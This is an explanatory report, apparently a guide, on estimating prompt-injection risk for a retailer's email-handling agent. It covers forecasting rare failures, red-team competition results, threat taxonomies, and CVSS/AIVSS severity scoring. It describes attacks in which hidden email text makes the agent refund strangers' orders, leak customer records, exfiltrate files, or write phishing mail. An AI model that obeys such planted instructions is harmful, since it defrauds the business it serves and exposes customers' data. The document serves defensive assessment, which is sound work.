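| Assumed chance per email for the other 30 goals (invented) | Share of all 40 goals reached in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
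|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 23% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23% | 26% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 24% | 32% | 72% |

The retailer's test can't be used to distinguish between these. Even if each email had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there would be about a 74% chance that all 300 emails for those goals would fail. But the forecasts for 1,000 attempts range from 25% to 72%. A smooth curve drawn through the results for one to ten attempts would hide this range, because the analyst's choice of formula determines the curve's shape beyond ten.

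A similar problem arises when a system goes into general use, because the number of different prompts grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that a small test would probably miss. Their method first estimates the probability that each prompt produces the unwanted behaviour. If the model refuses a prompt 99 times in 100, the method records a probability of 1% instead of a failed attack. Much of the risk at scale comes from the rare prompts with the highest probabilities, which form the tail of the distribution.

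To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotting each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst prompt represents the top 0.1%. Extending the line to the top 0.001% gives a forecast for the worst prompt in 100,000. They justify the straight line with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, which implies that the tails of many distributions become approximately straight when plotted this way.

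The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous because they make the system look safer than it is.

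Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes little compute. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Such forecasts can help decide where to test further, but they are too rough for a precise loss estimate.

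The method forecasts only the effect of scale. It assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt. Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. They expect the line to hold at larger scales, but haven't shown that it does. The retailer's data are also too coarse, because ten attempts at a goal are too few to distinguish a 1 in 1,000 chance of success from zero. Sampling 1,000 different emails 100 times each would take 100,000 runs.

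The method suits accidental failures better than fraud, since ordinary customers don't study the agent's weaknesses. Many tiny risks can still add up. If prompts have failure probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If an agent handles 100,000 ordinary emails a year and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering a wrong refund, the chance of at least one wrong refund that year is 63%. For deliberate attacks, the calculation uses only the number of hostile emails, which is presumably far smaller.

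### When the system changes

The retailer tested one version of its agent, with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. If it changes the underlying model, the rate it measured may no longer apply, because some models are much easier to compromise than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's tracker, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

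Changing a system's settings can also change its test results, and the effect can differ between tasks. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with and without "thinking", a setting in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts. With thinking on, attacks succeeded less often in coding tasks (7.03% of attempts, compared with 17.44% with it off) but more often in browser tasks (31.5%, compared with 17.8%). Someone who used the coding results to choose the setting for a browser agent would therefore have picked the less secure one.

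Vendors also adjust safeguards. According to Anthropic, an update in early 2026 cut false alarms in live traffic by a factor of 15. In browser tests of Opus 4.6, attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios under the old safeguards and three under the new ones. The count also rose by two for each of two older models. These differences are small enough to be chance, and the update may well have been worthwhile, but the old figure no longer described the product.

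When an agent gets new tools, attackers can pursue goals that nobody has tested. When CAISI extended AgentDojo, it added tasks in which the hijacked agent runs a program from an untrusted address, sends out a user's files in bulk, or writes personalised phishing emails. The agent frequently did each of these. If the retailer lets its agent change delivery addresses, it has no data on how readily an attacker could divert a parcel. Wider permissions can also increase the loss from a successful attack without changing the success rate, for example if the retailer raises its automatic refund limit from $50 to $500 (invented figures).

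Replaying old attacks after a change of model takes little effort, but the result is easy to misread because its meaning depends on whether the new model is more or less resistant than the old one. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that attacks developed against robust models tend to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Dziemian and colleagues found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks taken from one of the weakest models, Qwen3 VL 235B, beat Opus 4.5. So if the retailer moves to a more resistant model and its 24 successful emails all fail, it has learned little about new attacks. The same replay on a cheaper and weaker model could quickly reveal a serious problem.

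Results also become outdated when the system stays the same, because attackers improve. Opus 4.6, with thinking on, had a 0% attack success rate in one of Anthropic's computer-use tests. Anthropic then obtained a stronger automated attacker from Gray Swan, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, as the table above shows.

For this reason, a result should have an expiry date. The competition's organisers planned to renew it every quarter, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and then April, June, July and August. The retailer could reasonably treat a result as expired as soon as the model, tools, permissions or safeguards change, and after three months even if nothing changes. The three-month limit is a judgement based on the competition's original schedule, and no measurement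 supports that exact figure. The owner would need to repeat the full test for a new model, but only re-examine the refund goals for a higher refund limit.

### From a successful attack to a loss

OpenAI's tests in August 2026 put the success rate of hidden instructions against its GPT-5.6 Sol model at 3.77%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that this isn't the probability of a breach in production. For a hostile email to cost the retailer money, five things have to happen:

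- **Delivered:** the email gets past the filters and the agent reads it.
- **Followed:** the model acts on the hidden instruction.
- **Permitted:** the surrounding software lets the action through.
- **Undetected:** nobody stops the action in time.
- **Not reversed:** the retailer can't undo the damage afterwards.

A test of the model alone measures only whether the model follows the attacker's instruction. Testers often ensure that the attack reaches the model, as Anthropic did by choosing browser environments in which the model always saw it. They may also replace the payment system with a simulation that approves everything. Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they surround them with the right controls. A model-only test does not measure the effect of those controls.

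Testing a model without its deployed safeguards can greatly change the result. With thinking on, attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser test succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.08% with Anthropic's strongest set, which screens both incoming material and outgoing actions. No customer uses the configuration behind the higher figure, since the product always has some safeguards. Opus 5 with the full set resisted every attack in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are independent draws from the situations that matter, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed.

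Which success rate applies depends on what counts as detection. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 16% of attempts produced the action, and in about 53% of those the reply gave no sign of it, which gives the published rate of 8.5%. If the action is permanently deleting a file, a candid reply afterwards can't restore it, so 16% is the relevant figure. At the retailer, the attacker is the person reading the agent's reply, so any detection has to come from staff or from the software that monitors payments.

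The retailer's own test counted only completed actions. If the test system had the same limits as the live one, the test's success rates already combine "followed" and "permitted", so multiplying them by a separate figure for permissions would count those limits twice. The remaining links need their own estimates, preferably for each goal, because both the success rate and the damage differed greatly across CAISI's five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

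The next table follows two of the retailer's goals. The first is the refund on a stranger's order, which we again assume is the goal with five successes. The second is sending a customer's records to the attacker, which we assume is one of the goals with a single success.

| Link (all figures invented) | Refund on a stranger's order | Customer's records sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 60% | 60% |
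| Followed and permitted, from the test | 50% | 10% |
| Undetected until too late | 40% | 90% |
| Not reversed | 75% | 100% |
| Hostile email ends in a loss | 9% | 5.4% |

In the test, the refund attack succeeded five times as often as the theft of records. But it is less than twice as likely to end in a loss per hostile email sent, because the retailer watches its payments and can recover some of them, whereas it can't retrieve leaked records. Both test rates come from only ten attempts and are very uncertain, so the ranking could easily change.

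Multiplying the percentages for each link is valid only if each one applies to the emails that got through the previous links. If the spam filter removes the clumsy attacks, the ones that reach the agent will be better, and the agent may follow them more often than it followed the testers' average email. The same problem arises when multiplying the failure rates of any two safeguards, since an attack that gets past one may be more likely to get past the other. Measuring the links together avoids this. The retailer could place orders in the names of its own staff, send the test emails from outside through the live filters, and record how many refunds go out, how many are stopped, and how much of the money is recovered.

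## What does filing a finding under a threat taxonomy tell you?

Suppose the retailer has confirmed in its payment records that hidden text in an email made the agent refund a stranger's order. The testers want to file the finding under a recognised category so that engineers can look up known defences and an auditor can see what kind of threat it is. The label depends on which list they use, because the main lists classify different things.

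### What the main lists classify

MITRE ATLAS classifies what attackers do. It groups techniques (e.g. prompt injection) under tactics, the stages of an attack (e.g. gathering information about the target). MITRE's ATLAS data file (release 2026.07, from July 2026) lists a code and a date of last change for each tactic.

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) classifies attacks by the attacker's goal and access. For generative AI, the 2025 edition distinguishes four goals: making the system unavailable, corrupting its behavior, extracting private information, and getting help that the system should refuse to give. The attacker may control training data, send queries to the model, or plant text in material the model will read.

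The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes two lists for AI. Its Top 10 for LLM Applications, revised in August 2026, covers weaknesses in software built on a language model. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, from December 2025, covers models that take actions. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leads apply the agentic list when a model has tools it can call, memory that persists between sessions and consequences further downstream.

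The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published frameworks and sorts them by type of harm into seven domains, such as "misinformation" and "privacy and security". A second scheme sorts the same risks by whether a person or an AI system caused them, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment.

Testers also need to check which edition of the OWASP LLM list they are using. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the newest, although the 2026 edition was already elsewhere on the site. Both editions use the same ten codes, but eight changed meaning. For example, LLM06 was Excessive Agency in 2025 and is Unbounded Consumption in 2026. A report that cites "LLM06" without a year could therefore mean an agent with too much power or one that runs up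 a large computing bill.

### Filing the refund in each list

The testers search ATLAS for the attacker's method and find LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), which covers instructions hidden in an email. This code fits all 400 test emails, including the 376 that the judge counted as failures, because it describes the attempt rather than its result.

AI 100-2 classifies the attack as an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker controls only a piece of text that the agent reads. The attacker's goal is to corrupt what the agent does. If the hidden text had made the agent send out a customer's records, the attacker's access would be the same, but the goal would be to extract private information. AI 100-2 therefore separates two findings that share an ATLAS code.

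The refund fits both LLM01:2026 (Prompt Injection) and LLM03:2026 (Excessive Agency) in the OWASP list for LLM applications. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* traces excessive agency to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. The agent must be able to issue refunds, but it doesn't need permission to refund any order for anyone who writes in.

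The retailer's agent calls tools, so the agentic list applies as well. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario) gives examples for most of its entries. The example for ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack, is hidden prompts that made AI assistants leak data. The example for ASI02, Tool Misuse, is agents that used legitimate tools destructively. The refund fits both categories. An analyst might add ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, because the agent used its access on behalf of someone with no right to it. Another might object that nobody stole a password or took over an account.

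The finding fits most naturally in the MIT repository's subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Classified by cause, it is a deliberate act by a person after deployment.

| List | Label for the refund | What the label describes |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | AML.T0051, LLM Prompt Injection | The attacker's method |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection; integrity violation | The attacker's access and goal |
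| OWASP, LLM applications | LLM01:2026 and LLM03:2026 | The way in, and the excess power that made it costly |
| OWASP, agentic applications | ASI01 and ASI02, possibly ASI03 | How the agent misbehaved |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | The harm |

All these labels can be correct at once, but the first alone doesn't show that money left the company, and the last alone doesn't show that an email caused it.

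A single list can also mix causes with consequences. A diagram in the 2026 OWASP edition arranges its ten entries in three rings, which DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes. The outer ring holds entry points for an attack: prompt injection, the supply chain, and poisoned data or models. The middle ring holds conditions that make an attack worse, such as excessive agency. The centre holds three impacts: disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation. Eric adds that all four entries in the middle ring have dashed outlines because they can belong to more than one ring. For example, excessive agency can be the start of an attack if a tool is compromised.

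The stolen customer records fit this diagram, with a way in (LLM01), an amplifier (LLM03) and an impact (LLM02, Sensitive Information Disclosure). None of the impacts at the centre naturally describes the refund. The retailer lost money, but it disclosed no information and used no unusual amount of computing. Misinformation comes closest, since the agent acted on a false claim, but that entry concerns false output from the model. A retailer that used only this list would record how the fraud happened but would have no entry for the fraud itself.

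### A record that keeps cause, technique and consequence apart

The testers can avoid this loss by writing the record first and attaching labels afterwards. For the record, they can use the threat model ontology that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in January 2025. It defines the fields in which Microsoft's testers record a finding, from the system and the actor to the weakness and the impact, and how those fields relate to each other. One attack may use several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, and one weakness may need more than one repair.

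| Part | The refund (invented) | Label that fits this part |
|---|---|---|
| System | Version of the agent, with access to email, order records and refunds | None needed |
| Actor | A fraudster who can only send email | Deliberate act by a person (MIT) |
| Technique | Instructions hidden as white text in a complaint | AML.T0051 |
| Procedure | The exact email, the order it names and the steps to repeat the attack | None; labels are too general |
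| Weakness 1 | The model follows instructions found in a customer's text | LLM01:2026 |
| Weakness 2 | The refund tool doesn't check that the sender placed the order | LLM03:2026; CWE-862, Missing Authorization |
| Impact | The retailer pays a refund to someone who isn't owed one | Fraud (MIT) |

The code in the sixth row comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of flaws in ordinary software. It may be the most useful label in the table because it identifies a flaw that programmers have long known how to fix. They can make a payment tool check who owns an order, even though nobody knows how to stop a language model from ever following hidden instructions.

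One of Microsoft's five case studies shows why the weakness needs its own field. The team attacked an AI video-processing application and found that it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. An attacker could upload a crafted file that made the server request internal resources. The record lists three techniques from ATT&CK, the general catalogue of attacks, and the weakness CWE-918, but no ATLAS code. The flaw was not specific to AI, and the developers fixed it by updating FFmpeg and isolating it from the network. Testers who looked only for categories on an AI list could easily have missed it.

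The actors in two other case studies intend no harm. One is a distressed person who confides in a chatbot, and the other is an average user whose requests for pictures reveal gender bias. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with the impact and working back to the ways to cause it. They concede that individual frameworks are often too restrictive and invite other teams to take only the parts they need. The retailer might add a field for how its staff could have noticed the refund.

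### Why crosswalks match only partly

A crosswalk is a table that matches the categories of one taxonomy or standard to those of another. Several are available, and using one would save the retailer from searching every list by hand. The 2026 OWASP list has an appendix that matches its ten entries to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the appendix specifies which edition of each framework it uses. OWASP (2026) has also announced a separate crosswalk to established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

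Some matches are close to exact. MITRE's data file links the ATLAS reconnaissance tactic, AML.TA0002, to its ATT&CK counterpart, TA0043. Both tactics describe the same stage of an attack, and MITRE maintains both catalogues.

Most matches between different kinds of list are looser. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an online guide that matches 30 OWASP entries to ATLAS, links LLM01 to two techniques, AML.T0051 and AML.T0043. The second is crafting adversarial data, which can be one step in a prompt injection, so the link makes sense from OWASP to ATLAS. It doesn't hold in reverse, because many attacks that use AML.T0043 are not prompt injections, such as altering an image to fool a classifier that contains no language model. Translating a finding from one list to a second and then to a third can add an error of this kind at each step.

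A crosswalk can also link different kinds of things. One links the risks in OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), a method for scoring the severity of weaknesses in AI agents, to the requirements in AIUC-1, a standard for certifying agents. A match means that a requirement is relevant to a risk. A company could meet the requirement without removing the risk, and its agent might still accept the refund email.

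The same code can also mean different things in different editions of a list. pkgstats' *genai security crosswalk* lists an open-source package that matches the 2025 edition of OWASP's LLM list to 23 frameworks. Someone who looked up Misinformation there by its 2026 code, LLM07, would get the matches for leaked system prompts instead. A careful crosswalk would give the edition of both lists and mark each match as equal, broader, narrower or merely overlapping.

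### Would two analysts choose the same label?

Labels are of limited use for counting or comparing findings if analysts would label the same finding differently, and two of Microsoft's case studies suggest that they might. In both, the team got a model to ignore its safety training. In the first, it used instructions written over an image and recorded the technique as LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051), although the case study's title includes "jailbreaking". In the second, it used a misleading text prompt and recorded LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054). The use of an image may explain the different labels, but another analyst could justify using the same code for both.

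Real incidents can be just as ambiguous. An altered instruction in Amazon Q, a programming assistant, put users' computers at risk, although a syntax error blocked one destructive payload. DCOD discusses the case under Excessive Agency, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues use Amazon Q as their example of Tool Misuse. These labels come from different lists, so they don't contradict each other. But an analyst who considered how the altered instruction reached users might choose Supply Chain instead of Excessive Agency, and those two categories are on the same list.

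The retailer can measure agreement on its own findings. Suppose two analysts each choose one main OWASP label for the ten goals that the testers reached (all figures invented). Each picks Prompt Injection for eight goals and Excessive Agency for two. They agree on eight of the ten, seven times on Prompt Injection and once on Excessive Agency. That sounds good, but two people who both choose Prompt Injection 80% of the time would often agree by luck. The expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two labellers, removes this part:

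κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two analysts' chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ten goals are too few for a precise figure, but the calculation shows that analysts can agree 80% of the time and still have a real difference of opinion.

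Much of that difference would disappear if the analysts could record both labels, because they may agree on what happened and disagree only about which part is the main one. For the remaining cases, they need a written rule. For example, the retailer could decide that Excessive Agency applies whenever a check outside the model would have stopped the action.

### How OWASP ranked its ten entries

OWASP's list also ranks its categories, and many readers presumably treat the order as a list of priorities. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers, programs that sort the records into categories, and that 6,639 of the records (86%) had enough detail to classify. The vote counted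 for about 75% of the ranking and the incidents for about 25%. The project leads kept the incidents' share small so that one noisy year of data could not outweigh the practitioners' votes.

Prompt Injection stayed first and Sensitive Information Disclosure second. Excessive Agency rose from sixth to third, and Unbounded Consumption from tenth to sixth. Misinformation, which had ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incidents, rose from ninth to seventh. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP had widened the entry's scope. A change in rank shows only a change relative to the other entries. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, told ReversingLabs that Improper Output Handling fell because the entries above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safe.

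Prompt injection's first place is surprising because, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the OWASP report states that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. The weights alone don't obviously explain how it stayed first. If OWASP had simply taken a weighted average of the two ranks, prompt injection, first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure had similar ranks in the vote and the incidents. If it was second in both, it would have scored 2 and taken first place.

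Averaging scores instead of ranks could keep prompt injection first, but only if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit on incidents. For example, if it trailed by 60 points out of 100 on incidents, it would need to lead the vote by more than 20. So either the voters put it far ahead, or the project combined the two sources less mechanically.

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Companies work hard to block prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach the public databases, and the count understates the danger. This is plausible, since tests show that deployed safeguards can stop most attacks. But companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive data, where the vote and the incidents agree. For the defence effect to explain both results, defences against injection would have to work much better than defences against leaks. That fits badly with Wilson's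 remark to ReversingLabs that injection techniques are improving faster than models learn to detect them.

OWASP's explanation that a low count of injection incidents reflects defensive effort also needs more support than the count itself. Practitioners would naturally take a high count as proof of danger, so if a low count is taken as proof of effort, no count could lower the entry's ranking. Better evidence would come from comparing companies with strong and weak defences, or from logs of blocked attempts.

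Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a blog post by a security vendor, attributes the gap to practitioners worrying about attackers, whereas many recorded failures happened without one, because the model was wrong and something downstream relied on it. This explains the gap well for Misinformation. It also explains sensitive information better, because data can leak by accident as well as through an attack. The post also claims the record shows that the most expensive failures are those without an attacker. A high rank by number of incidents can't establish that, since one large fraud may cost more than a thousand wrong answers.

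A simpler explanation may be how the incidents are labeled. Prompt injection is an attack method, and people tend to report an incident by its result. DCOD describes an attack in which invisible characters in shared documents caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to leak a login code for Slack, a workplace messaging service. A short record might mention only the leaked code. If each record gets a single label, the incident then counts as Sensitive Information Disclosure rather than Prompt Injection. OWASP could test this by rereading a sample of the records and noting the attack method and the impact separately, as on Microsoft's form. If many of the leaks began with an injection, the missing incidents were recorded under other labels.

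The source of the records probably matters too, because vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in products that many people use. An email that tricks only one retailer's agent into issuing refunds is unlikely to get an entry, however much it costs that retailer.

These explanations are compatible, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Prompt injection's first place is best read as the practitioners' judgement that it is dangerous and hard to prevent. There are good reasons for that judgement, but it concerns LLM applications in general and doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds or what it costs. Eric concludes from the ring diagram that there is no standard answer to which of the ten entries a company should fix first. The company has to decide which impact it can least tolerate.

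### Counting findings, and counting categories

Managers often want a chart of findings per category. For the retailer, it would show 24 findings under Prompt Injection and none under Data and Model Poisoning. The testers sent only emails and never tried to tamper with the agent's data, so the zero doesn't mean the agent is safe from poisoning.

The number of findings also depends on how many times the testers tried each goal. The refund produced five findings in ten attempts. With 100 attempts it would probably have produced about 50, and its bar on the chart would have grown even though the agent hadn't changed. The theft of customer records produced one finding, so it looks a fifth as serious as the refund on the chart, but a single theft could cost far more.

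The total also depends on what is counted. If the retailer's engineers traced the 24 findings to the model's tendency to follow hidden text and one missing check in the tools, the retailer could report two weaknesses instead. If each finding has two OWASP labels, the bars add up to 48. None of these totals measures how often attackers would try or what they would take.

Counting the categories tested is just as misleading. Suppose a vendor's test sends one attack for each of OWASP's ten LLM entries, and the agent resists them all. The vendor reports ten out of ten categories covered and no failures. But one failed attack is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true attack success rate as high as 95% in that category. And if attacks in every category had a 10% chance of success, the agent would still pass the whole test about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

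The categories also differ greatly in size. In the 2026 edition, Prompt Injection (LLM01) includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, and instructions that stay in an agent's memory after the conversation ends. The retailer's 400 emails contained only text and tested none of these, but a tick beside LLM01 wouldn't show that. A tick from 2025 would refer to a narrower category. Ticking all ten categories also isn't always the right goal. For example, the entry on vector and embedding weaknesses is barely relevant if the agent finds orders by number and never searches documents by meaning.

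Ticking every category in a taxonomy also doesn't cover problems outside it. The refund has no proper impact category in OWASP's diagram, and the flaw in Microsoft's video application was an ordinary software bug. Calculating a coverage percentage would require a complete list of what could go wrong, and no taxonomy is presented as one.

### What labels are good for

The lists are still worth using, because a label links a finding to other people's experience. If a retailer files "our agent refunded a stranger's order after reading an odd email" under "indirect prompt injection combined with excessive agency", engineers elsewhere can recognise the problem and search for similar cases. One similar case involves the programming tool Cursor. DCOD reports that attackers could extract whole databases through its connection to Supabase, a database service, because the assistant was using an unrestricted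 administrator account. Like the retailer's agent, it had far more access than its task required.

A label also leads to recommended defences. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, OWASP's advice for Excessive Agency is to minimise the tools an agent can use and each tool's functions and permissions. The retailer could limit the refund tool to orders placed from the sender's address, and require a person to approve large refunds. Both would work even when the model follows the instructions in the hidden text.

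An agent that answers customers' email has little need to refund strangers' orders, so the retailer would lose almost nothing by removing that power. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that restricting agents also limits their ability to find and repair their own security gaps, and that systems need better feedback instead of more barriers. He may be right about an agent that maintains software.

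Testers can also use a list to find gaps in a test, as long as they write down what they did under each entry instead of ticking it off. The table shows part of such a review for the retailer.

| OWASP entry (2026) | What the 40 goals tested (invented) | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Hidden text in emails | Try images and attachments |
| LLM04 Supply Chain | Nothing | Find out who wrote the software that connects the agent to email |
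| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Nothing | Send an email designed to make the agent repeat a costly lookup |
| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | One goal: reveal the agent's instructions | Check those instructions for passwords |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Not applicable | Review if the retailer adds document search |

The supply chain row is relevant even to a company that only wants to answer customers' email. DCOD describes an unofficial package called postmark-mcp, which connected AI systems to an email service and added a hidden recipient to messages. It intercepted the email of about 300 organisations. The retailer could send its agent thousands of hostile emails without discovering a package like that, but an engineer could find it by reading the list of installed software.

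## How do findings become severity scores and risk tiers?

The retailer's engineers can't tell from a category which of the ten weaknesses to repair first. Security teams usually decide this by giving each weakness a severity score, then setting deadlines for ranges of scores. Many teams base their scores on CVSS, and OWASP's score for AI agents also builds on it.

### CVSS and attacks that work only sometimes

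Under version 4.0 of CVSS, an analyst answers eleven questions about a weakness. Five concern how hard it is to exploit, including whether the attacker needs an account. The other six concern damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both in the vulnerable system and in any systems beyond it. The answers give a base score, which assumes a reasonable worst case. A company can refine the score with optional answers about current attacks and its own defences. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, says the fully refined score approximates risk much more closely than the base score alone.

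According to its official specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) bases its scores on experts' rankings. Counting optional answers, there are about 15 million possible combinations of answers. The developers sorted these into 270 sets of similar severity and used experts' comparisons to put the sets in order. Experts then chose the boundaries between the severity bands, from Low to Critical. The developers spread the sets in each band over the scores available there, for example 7.0 to 8.9 for High. The score therefore shows a weakness's place in an order, and the distance between two scores depends partly on how many sets are in each band.

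None of the eleven questions covers how often an attack works. FIRST states that the one on attack complexity doesn't relate to the time or number of attempts an attacker would need. The one on attack requirements comes closer. Its answer is "None" if the attacker can expect success in all or most instances, and "Present" if success depends on conditions such as a race condition (a flaw that can be exploited only when two events happen in a particular order). An attacker may have to try several times to exploit a race condition.

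The retailer's refund attack worked in five of ten attempts, and the theft of customer records worked in one of ten. An analyst could reasonably answer "Present" for both, and also for an attack that works once in 10,000 tries. Also answering "High" for complexity would hardly help distinguish them, because the scoring method combines the two questions into one group with only two levels, one for attacks that face no obstacle and one for all others.

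FIRST also excludes monetary losses from CVSS. If the retailer raised its automatic refund limit from $50 to $500, the base score would stay the same unless the analyst judged that the integrity impact had risen from Low to High. Suppose the analyst scores the refund at 6.3 and the records at 8.2 (both scores are invented).

### How AIVSS raises the score

OWASP's AIVSS takes the CVSS base score and raises it according to what the agent can do, on the premise that the same flaw does more damage in a more capable system. In OWASP's example, a database flaw scores 8.0 in a passive reporting tool, but the same flaw has much worse consequences in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. Version 0.8, apparently still the latest in October 2026, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

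The calculation has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum is the total of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the weakness, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.50 if the weakness is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for absent or weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The score uses the same bands as CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9, and Critical from 9.0.

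The table gives the ratings on the ten factors for one of OWASP's worked cases and for the retailer's agent. In OWASP's case, a disgruntled employee plants false material in the database that a company's public relations agent uses, and the agent then leaks internal data.

| Factor | What earns the full 1.0 | OWASP's memory case | Retailer's agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in live or critical systems without human approval | 1.0 | 1.0 |
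| Tools | Broad, powerful tools | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Language | Natural-language prompts directly drive planning and tools | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | Highly variable behaviour with weak guards | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory across sessions | 1.0 | 0.5 |
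| Identity | Can take on other roles while running | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **7.5** | **5.0** |

The planted material has a CVSS score of 5.8, which is 4.2 below the maximum. Multiplying 4.2 by 0.75 and then by 0.97 gives an uplift of 3.06. With no mitigation, the score rises to 8.86, which rounds to 8.9 and moves the weakness from Medium to High, just below Critical.

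That last tenth of a point depends on a debatable rating. If another assessor gave 1.0 instead of 0.5 for non-determinism, the score would be 9.1, which is Critical. The 1.0 for self-modification is harder to defend. OWASP justifies it by saying that the agent modifies its own context when it retrieves from the poisoned database, but its definition of a 1.0 requires an agent that can alter its tools or control flow, or generate and execute code. Reading a database isn't any of those, and a self-modification rating of 0 would make the score 8.4.

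With the 0.97 multiplier and no mitigation, the retailer's refund weakness scores 8.1 (High) and its records weakness scores 9.1 (Critical).

### What the formula does to the scores

For OWASP's memory case, with its factor sum of 7.5 and multiplier of 0.97, the formula before mitigation simplifies to:

score = 7.275 + 0.2725 × CVSS

Each CVSS point therefore adds only about a quarter of a point to the AIVSS score. A weakness with a CVSS score of 5 gets 8.6, and one with a score of 9 gets 9.7. Even the slightest weakness, with a CVSS score of 0.1, gets 7.3, so every unmitigated flaw in an agent like this is rated High or Critical. Those with a CVSS score of 6.2 or more are all Critical. Because the Low and Medium bands go unused, the ratings are less useful to an engineer trying to separate urgent repairs from minor ones.

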